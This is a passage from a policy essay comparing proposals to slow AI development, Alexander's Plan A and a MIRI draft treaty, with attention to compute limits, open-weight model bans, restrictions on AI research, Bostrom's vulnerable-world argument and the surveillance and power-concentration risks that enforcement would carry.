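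Plan A makes this harder because it would require AI companies to publish their research. Publication is meant to spread power by letting any company with enough chips build a comparable model, but it would also give every efficiency gain to people outside the monitored data centers. The plan relies on a limit on computation to keep publication safe, and that limit would not restrain someone who trained on unregistered machines.

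Redesigned chips would restrict what people could do without observing them. A phone that could not train large models would not need to report its owner's activity. Existing phones and laptops could not be redesigned, so they would remain a problem until they wore out.

### Models that anyone can download

Alexander says that Plan A would ban big companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. The ban would apply to a small number of companies, most of them Chinese, since recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train. Nobody would search private computers for existing models. He argues that companies might stop giving models away by then anyway, because giving away a $10 billion model would be expensive.

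The argument for a ban is that a company can add safeguards to a model it runs itself, but not to one whose weights others have already downloaded. Alexander mentions that the US government banned Anthropic's model Claude Fable because of concerns about hacking and terrorism, then allowed its return once Anthropic promised more safeguards. Such a condition would not work for a model already on thousands of private machines.

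Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall models that have already been released. They count between 50 and 100 models trained above the level they would forbid by mid-2025, many of them downloadable. Their draft would let people keep using these models but not modify them with more than 10²³ operations of further training. That rule looks hard to enforce, because sixteen H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could do that much training in about ten weeks. Officials would have to rely on informers or notice the improved model.

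Critics of Plan A object most to the loss of privacy. A medium-sized company can now run an open model on its own servers, and an individual can choose a provider that promises to keep no records. Few people use these options, but the critics compare them to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't use it, because the police cannot treat everyone who does as a suspect. If new open models disappeared, people who wanted the best AI would have to use machines that governments could monitor.

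Plan A's promise to keep no records of consumers' conversations would cover little of this use. Worldwide, the plan would allow computing power equivalent to at most 100,000 H100s to run with a full guarantee, another 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee, and 100 billion with none. If all three categories were full, about 0.1% of the computing power would carry any privacy guarantee. Critics also point out that a government could drop the guarantee and keep everything else, since nothing in the plan would penalize it for doing so. Kill switches would enforce the plan's limits on training, but it has no comparable way to enforce the privacy rule. Plan A's defenders reply that governments can already demand chat records from companies, and that people who disliked one country's rules could choose an AI company in another.

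### Researchers

The MIRI draft would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on methods of training outside monitored facilities, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. The treaty's technical body would classify each activity as prohibited or controlled. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or weather modeling, would remain unrestricted.

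Scher and colleagues would restrict the research of a small profession to avoid monitoring nearly everyone's computers. They say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about it, but they think it necessary because algorithms would otherwise keep improving until consumer computers became dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

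The size of the profession depends on where officials draw the boundary. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, about a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. The authorities would interview people who used to do restricted research, monitor where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, though the researcher's own government could supervise.

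The Additional Protocol is much less strict about research. States have to report some applied nuclear research but don't have to stop it, and they report on projects, not on individual researchers' moves between jobs. Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol's short-notice visits as a precedent for interviewing researchers, but the precedent is weak because the Protocol gives inspectors no right to question employees. UN inspectors did question scientists in Iraq after 1991, but under terms imposed on a defeated country.

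Another of their precedents is the International Science and Technology Center, which has paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work since 1994. The center monitored their work, but the scientists had applied for its money, whereas a former AI researcher who took a job at a bank would have no choice about being monitored. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments might consider widening the definition of crimes against humanity to include deliberately trying to build superintelligence at humanity's expense.

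American export controls on another kind of algorithm, encryption, worked poorly. Until 1996 they treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad within months of its release in 1991. Federal investigators pursued him for about three years before dropping the case, and his supporters meanwhile published the program's code as a printed book, which they could legally export. The controls did slow the use of encryption in commercial products. A ban on AI research might similarly delay companies much more than a determined individual.

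On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares also warn that even if governments banned new models and large concentrations of chips, people could still study how existing models work and use what they learned to invent more efficient algorithms. Safety researchers study the same inner workings to find out whether a model can be trusted, and a treaty is meant to give them time to do so. A research ban would therefore have to distinguish between similar experiments partly by their purpose, so officials would need to know what researchers intended as well as what they did.

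### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a catastrophic technology became easy to use. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, unless that civilization changes how it governs itself. He argues that humanity has so far avoided drawing one mainly by luck, since nobody knew in advance how hard nuclear weapons would be to make.

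Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, thousands of people would be able to do it. Punishment would not be enough, so governments would have to prevent nearly every attack. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious.

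Bostrom does not recommend building this system now. He writes that surveillance and global governance could themselves lead to lasting tyranny, and that even a system kept in reserve would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", because someone might switch it on for another purpose. He claims that if a black ball exists, a world without strong preventive policing or global governance would very probably be devastated. A reader can accept this and still think a black ball unlikely, or prefer the risk of devastation to such surveillance.

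Bostrom's argument is the best support for Thiel's fear. If a laptop were enough to build a superintelligence that could kill everyone, preventing it might require somebody to monitor every keystroke. Bostrom and Thiel agree about what enforcement would then take, but disagree about whether it could be justified. Defenders of a ban hope to avoid choosing between surveillance and catastrophe by using another of Bostrom's options, which is to restrict the technology itself so that laptops never become powerful enough.

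### Whether light monitoring could last

People who want to slow AI disagree about whether monitoring as light as the IAEA's could work for decades. Those who think it could work argue that governments can stop technical progress. If consumer machines were approaching a dangerous level, governments could halt improvements in transistors and training methods, delaying the danger for perhaps a century. Ordinary computer science would continue, but the authorities would likely visit a researcher who released a method that doubled training efficiency. Proponents also think that large investments drive most progress, and that ending them would stop most of it, helped by a stigma like the one around nuclear weapons.

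Their critics reply that algorithm research does not need large investments. A researcher can test many ideas on a few chips, and someone working mostly from theory might find a method far more efficient than today's. Many more people would want to do independent AI research than have ever wanted to design better bombs. The chips used for AI training quickly multiply large tables of numbers, which is also useful for graphics, engineering and science, so a ban on better ones would prevent far more useful work than a ban on centrifuges. One critic expects that, if progress continued, within 10 to 15 years someone could train a model better than today's best on equipment that hardly counts as a data center.

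Laser enrichment of uranium offers some evidence about which side is right. Researchers have explored it openly since the 1970s, and physicists in most countries can freely work on the lasers themselves. Governments have mostly intervened late, when a company was close to having a working plant. Nobody has found a cheap way to do it in a basement, but that may be more because the physics is hard than because of the controls.

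If somebody invented a cheap way to enrich uranium, governments could still control the uranium itself. AI has no equivalent safeguard, because an efficient training algorithm needs only data and ordinary chips, and billions of people would already own the chips. The optimists' case therefore depends on stopping algorithmic progress before consumer hardware is enough to train dangerous AI. They may be right that no panopticon would be needed if governments managed this, but stopping that progress would require the research controls that make the MIRI draft much more intrusive than the IAEA.

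### Which path concentrates more power

Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the current trajectory carries more. They see the centralization of AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers as open to abuse, and propose narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They also note that the US government already carries out extensive surveillance, including of Americans. This is true but an odd reassurance, since critics of a ban tend to see existing surveillance as part of the problem.

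Their main argument is that racing would be worse. They write that if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, one to ten people would probably control it and could gain an unrivaled military and economic advantage. Alexander argues similarly for Plan A. He expects the default race to end with one company dominating the economy or merging with the most ambitious parts of its government. Plan A would aim for 10 to 15 companies in three to five countries, all with about equally good AI.

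This comparison is persuasive if a single winner is likely. It is weaker if several companies would remain closely matched without a treaty, because competition might then limit each of them. A treaty would also give officials its powers from the first day, whereas the dictatorship it is meant to prevent might never arise. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away should give the treaty's dangers more weight than someone who expects it in two years.

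Critics of Plan A add that it would shift power from the companies to the governments that ran the deal. Under the plan, chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt the other's data centers. But the plan has no agreed procedure for deciding what counts as a violation, so disputes would be settled by bargaining between Washington and Beijing, each able to threaten the other's economy. The critics also argue that every plan that spreads power has a similar version that does not, and that the governments in charge would prefer that version. Alexander shares part of this worry, noting that a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models and skip the rule that companies publish their research.

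### Where checking sites becomes watching people

A count of the chips in a data center would be useful without any information about people, so it is not surveillance of a population. A register of who bought small clusters would be useless without names, because officials would not know whom to visit. A record of researchers' jobs is itself information about individuals.

Under the MIRI draft, inspection would become surveillance of people in two areas, hardware and research. For hardware, this would happen gradually as the monitored clusters got smaller, starting at around a hundred chips, where undercover agents replace satellites. For research, it would happen as soon as the treaty took effect. The fourth premise fails for the research controls because none of the three arms-control regimes tracked individual scientists, but it can still hold for large data centers.

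Governments could slow the spread of monitoring to smaller sites by stopping chips from improving. The draft would ban research into more efficient AI chips and would allow limits on how many are made each year. Most of the monitoring would then fall on a few manufacturers, and Scher and colleagues say that watching those companies would be cheaper than watching their employees. But halting chip progress would make computing more expensive for people who have nothing to do with AI, and it would not stop algorithms from improving.

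Checks built into the machines could protect privacy. An AI chip could refuse to run any program that lacked an approved digital signature, as iPhones and game consoles already do, without sending anyone a report. People could still write and run any software they liked on ordinary processors. The danger is that whoever approves the signatures could also block programs for other reasons. In 2017, for example, Apple removed apps that evade China's internet censorship from its Chinese app store to comply with Chinese law. Bostrom suggests that several independent parties should have to agree before a surveillance system can operate, and the same rule could apply to the signing keys.

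Expiry clauses could also limit the powers, but the MIRI draft has none. It would run indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and either the United States or China could block any amendment. A state could leave on 12 months' notice, but leaving would be much harder than it was under New START, because the state would first have to give up or disable its monitored chips and could still face attack if it went back to dangerous work.

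The United States has had mixed results with expiry dates on surveillance powers. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, lapsed in March 2020 when Congress did not renew it. Congress renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and the last renewal widened the range of companies that could be made to help with surveillance. An expiry date forces a debate, but officials who hold a power usually have the best arguments for keeping it because they can point to secret successes.

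A treaty could set expiry dates only on the rules for monitoring people, such as interviews and the tracking of researchers' jobs, and leave the chip counts in place. Governments would then have to agree every few years that monitoring researchers was still worthwhile. But if they let those rules lapse and research resumed, the computation needed for a dangerous model would start to fall again, and within a few years inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.
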